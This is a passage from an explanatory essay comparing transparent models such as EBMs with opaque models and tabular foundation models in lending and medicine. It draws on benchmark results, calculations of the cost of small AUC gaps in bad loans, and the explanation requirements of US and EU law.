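Steerling avoids this problem because it explains the model's own words instead of trying to reproduce them. But with up to 160 concepts at each position, a 100-word answer could involve 16,000 contributions. Madsen and colleagues add these up over a passage and list the largest. The list can show that a passage drew heavily on football, but not how the model arrived at the score it gives for a match or whether that score is right.

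## Transparent against opaque models in medicine and lending (2019–2026)

A hospital or bank that insists on a readable model needs to know how much accuracy it gives up. This is easiest to measure on tabular data with meaningful variables, because researchers can fit every kind of model to the same records. In 2019 Rudin called it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. A few readable models that match opaque ones are enough to show that a loss isn't inevitable, but not how large it usually is.

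*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining gap can still matter. Suppose that always predicting the most common outcome is wrong 30% of the time and the best model is wrong 10% of the time. A simple model that achieves 90% of this improvement is wrong 12% of the time, so it makes 20% more mistakes than the best model.

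Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. They tuned the settings of every model, which took 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data. This supports Rudin, but additive models could still perform slightly worse on average, or much worse on some datasets.

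### The EBM among 16 methods

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a benchmark that compares the EBM with other methods. They manually reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51, rejecting the others for reasons such as duplication, artificial data or too few cases. They tested 16 methods, each with its default settings and up to 200 other configurations. They also tested ensembles of several configurations of the same method.

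TabArena ranks the methods with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one method's rating is $d$ points above another's, its expected chance of doing better on a dataset is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

The benchmark sets a random forest with default settings at 1,000 points. A model with a 400-point lead over another beats it about ten times out of eleven.

| Method | Elo, default | Elo, tuned ensemble | Error the best method would remove |
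|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network | 1246 | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1206 | 1532 | 8.3% |
| EBM | 1202 | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 856 | 919 | 30.6% |

The last column describes the tuned ensembles. With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM have equal ratings. Tuning and ensembling add 326 points to LightGBM's rating but only 90 to the EBM's, so the EBM then has a one-in-five chance of beating LightGBM on a given dataset. Comparisons at default settings, which are common in papers about the EBM, therefore overstate its relative performance. The EBM came 11th of the 16 methods when each was ranked by its best version. It would still beat linear models on about nine datasets in ten.

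The tuned ensemble is also a little less transparent than a single EBM. Averaging several EBMs' log-odds scores gives another additive model, whose curves a reader can plot, but averaging their probabilities does not.

Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so the last column better shows what a user would lose. For a yes-or-no outcome, TabArena defines error as 1 minus the AUC. If the best method on a dataset has an AUC of 0.900, its error is 0.100. A method with 14.4% removable error would then have an error of 0.100/0.856, or about 0.117, and an AUC of 0.883. The same calculation gives AUCs of 0.891 for LightGBM and 0.856 for logistic regression.

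### Loans, bankruptcies and patients

Those averages include many problems from physics and chemistry, where the EBM did badly. In predicting a property of proteins, its typical error was 4.23, compared with 3.38 for LightGBM and 2.91 for the best method. The results were different on the datasets closest to lending and medicine, for which the table gives AUCs. The first three columns use tuned ensembles, and the last uses the best version of any single method.

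| Dataset | Cases | Logistic regression | EBM | LightGBM | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer loans | 150,000 | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Credit-card default | 30,000 | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Home-equity credit | 10,459 | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.796 |
| Polish bankruptcies | 5,910 | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.981 |
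| Diabetes | 768 | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.844 |

On the three largest credit datasets, the EBM scores within 0.004 of the best method. Logistic regression, which banks have traditionally used, scores much further below the best, so a bank that switched to an EBM would get most of the available improvement and still have a model it can read. On the consumer loans, nine different methods scored between 0.863 and 0.867, which suggests that the ten inputs contain little information beyond what these methods already use.

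The Polish bankruptcy data are a clear exception. TabPFNv2, a neural network for tabular data, did best there, with an error of 0.019, about half the EBM's 0.036. On German credit and diabetes, the differences are smaller than the variation between test groups.

Two other medical datasets have more than two possible outcomes, so Erickson and colleagues scored the models on them by log loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that a model gave to the true outcome. A typical value of $p$ is $e^{-\text{loss}}$. On complications after a heart attack, the EBM's loss of 0.445 and LightGBM's 0.453 both correspond to a typical probability of 64%. On health risks during pregnancy, the typical probability was 57% for the EBM, 63% for LightGBM and 67% for the best method. So even within medicine, a transparent model may predict as well as an opaque one or substantially worse, and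 a hospital has to measure the difference on its own problem. The stroke models that Liu and Yang audited also performed almost equally well.

### What a small difference costs

Imagine that 10,000 people apply for loans and 500 of them would default. The lender sets its cut-off so that it refuses 10% of the applicants who would repay. To convert an AUC into a number of bad loans, we have to assume something about the scores. The usual simple assumption is that the scores of defaulters and non-defaulters form two bell curves of equal width. The share of defaulters that the lender refuses is then

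$$\text{sensitivity} = \Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}) - 1.28\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value, and 1.28 is the value with 90% of the curve below it. With the AUCs from the consumer loans, this gives:

| Model | AUC | Defaulters refused | Bad loans granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.841 | 276 | 224 |
| EBM | 0.865 | 305 | 195 |
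| LightGBM | 0.867 | 307 | 193 |

The EBM misses two or three more bad loans per 10,000 applications than LightGBM, and logistic regression misses 29 more than the EBM. At a loss of $10,000 per bad loan, the lender would lose roughly $25,000 more with the EBM than with LightGBM. With the AUCs from the Polish bankruptcy data, and again assuming 500 failures in 10,000, the best model would catch about 27 more failures than the EBM.

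Inspecting a model can easily be worth more than two or three loans. If a data error makes 100 applicants look safe when 20 of them will default, a lender that approves them all makes 20 bad loans. Someone who reads the model's curves might notice the error before the loans are made, but they might also miss it, as most of the data scientists did with the planted errors in the income model. A language model might also find the same error in a black box by querying it.

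For a medical test, the conversion is simpler if the sensitivities are known. The number of extra missed cases equals the number of patients times the share with the condition times the difference in sensitivity. If 2% of 10,000 patients have an injury, each percentage point of lost sensitivity means two more missed injuries. The seriousness of a missed injury then matters more than the size of the gap in AUC.

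AUC is also a poor guide to a model's errors at a particular cut-off. Liyanage and Thayasivam tuned an EBM on credit-card records with 123 frauds in the test set. Tuning raised the AUC from 0.9828 to 0.9832, yet the model missed 30 frauds instead of 26 and raised 13 false alarms instead of 10. On the income data, starting the EBM from another model's predictions lowered the AUC from 0.929 to 0.927. The number of high earners it missed rose from 646 to 858, while false alarms fell from 378 to 153. In both experiments, the errors depended more on where the model's scores fell relative to the cut-off than on its AUC, so a lender should compare models at the cut-off it will use.

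### Models trained before they see the table

Opaque models have improved quickly since 2025. The new methods are tabular foundation models, neural networks that learn how to predict from tables before they are applied to a real problem. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes one trained entirely on artificial tables. An analyst gives it the training records and the new cases together, and it makes predictions without changing any of its parameters.

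For yes-or-no outcomes and other categories, the last step of TabPFN-3 is a weighted vote among the training records:

$$p = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \alpha_n^{(h)}\, y_n$$

Here $y_n$ is the outcome of training record $n$, and $\alpha_n^{(h)}$ is the weight that one of $H$ parallel parts of the network gives to that record. Each part's weights add up to 1. If past patients who died receive 30% of the weight on average, the predicted risk of death is 30%. A doctor could in principle list the past patients who received the most weight. But the weights come from a network with 53 million parameters, so the doctor could not follow why the network treated those patients as similar. In practice the system averages several such predictions, each from a differently transformed copy of the table.

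The next version, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026), reports first place among 89 entries on TabArena. The standard version has an Elo rating of 1866, and a slower version that uses more computation per prediction has 1910. The slower version beat the best method that is not a foundation model on 96% of the test splits.

These ratings are not comparable with the 2025 ones because an Elo rating depends on the opponents, and the opponents got stronger. LightGBM's tuned ensemble fell from 1532 points in 2025 to 1404 in the new table, though it seems to be the same entry, with almost the same training time. The share of LightGBM's error that the best method would remove also nearly doubled, from 8.3% to 16.4%.

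Prior Labs' new tables don't include the EBM, but TabPFN-3.5 can be compared with it through LightGBM. TabPFN-3.5's removable share is 7.0%, so its error is about 0.836/0.930, or 90%, of LightGBM's. In 2025, LightGBM's error was about 93% of the EBM's. Multiplying these ratios suggests that TabPFN-3.5 has around 16% less error than the EBM, which would raise an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.83. This estimate is rough because it combines averages over all 51 datasets, including those from physics. The true gain is probably much smaller on the consumer loans, where so many methods had already tied.

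Several of TabArena's creators, including Erickson and Purucker, now work on TabPFN. The benchmark's datasets and code are public, so others can check the results.

### New hospitals and later years

TabArena divides each dataset at random, so the test cases come from the same places and years as the training cases. A hospital that buys a model usually treats different patients from those in the developers' data. A second benchmark, BeyondArena, includes tests on groups absent from training, such as a new hospital, and on cases from later dates.

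TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall on BeyondArena, but tuned ensembles of conventional neural networks still do best on new groups, later dates and very large tables. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 matches the best older methods on new groups and later dates. Its large lead on random splits therefore doesn't fully carry over to these two tests, which matter most in medicine. The PECARN rules have passed a prospective test on new patients at hospitals, which is stronger evidence for using a model than a place on either leaderboard.

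### Foundation models in credit

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compares 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults, and 27 methods on seven datasets that record how much of a loan the lender lost after a default. Two foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results without being tuned for the task. Their lead was largest when cases were few or defaults were rare.

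This weakens Rudin's argument that some simple model will probably fit limited data about as well as the best one, because it compares models that learn only from the data at hand. A foundation model also uses what it learned from artificial tables, which helps most when the lender has few records. A bank with a new type of loan and a handful of defaults may therefore lose more accuracy by choosing a transparent model than a bank with 150,000 past loans.

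Banks don't choose models on accuracy alone. Baesens and colleagues write that logistic regression is still an important reference model for regulators and the industry. They describe boosted trees, often with a post-hoc explanation such as SHAP, as the standard solution where lenders want the most accurate risk scores. They also cite studies in which additive models and other readable methods lost little accuracy in credit scoring.

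### Tasks without a table

The strongest argument for opaque models comes from tasks that don't start with tabular data. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the system and a group of generalist physicians worked through the same kinds of simulated case. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

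A 47-point difference in accuracy means 4,700 more correct diagnoses per 10,000 hard cases. No plausible benefit of reading a model's curves would make up for that. There is also no transparent competitor. A rule list can specify what to do about seven known signs, but it can't be used to choose which of thousands of possible questions to ask a patient with an unknown disease.

However, the cases were simulated, and the comparison was with physicians. A written case has a known answer and its findings are available on request, while a real patient may forget a symptom or decline a test. A hospital could also combine the two approaches, using MAI-DxO to suggest a diagnosis and a short validated rule to decide a narrow question such as whether to scan a child's head.

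### What the law asks for

The main laws on automated decisions in lending and medicine call for explanations or a chance to review the reasons, but none of those described here requires a transparent model. Rudin's stronger proposal, to forbid a black box where an equally accurate transparent model exists, therefore goes beyond them.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B entitle rejected credit applicants to the specific main reasons for the decision. A lender can't answer only that the applicant's score was too low. The law doesn't prescribe a kind of model, but the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender used. A lender with an additive model can read the reasons from the terms that lowered the score. A lender with a black box has to rely on an explanation method such as SHAP, and it breaks the rule if the explanation names the wrong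 factors.

The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements. High-risk uses include assessing creditworthiness and triaging emergency patients. The Act's 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for such systems by up to 16 months. Because the right applies only to high-risk systems, delaying the rules that define them would in effect delay the right.

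The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian refused a €10-a-month mobile-phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that providing a complex formula is not enough, because the person must be able to understand which of their data were used and how. A bank that only printed an EBM's lookup tables would probably fail this test. It could pass by telling the applicant how a different income or payment record would have changed the result, which is easy to calculate exactly with an additive model.

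Under American law, software that advises doctors can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this review condition in its guidance on decision-support software. A four-line rule can easily meet the condition. Software that analyses medical images can't use the exemption, but the FDA can still authorise its sale as a device, and has done so for many systems built on neural networks.
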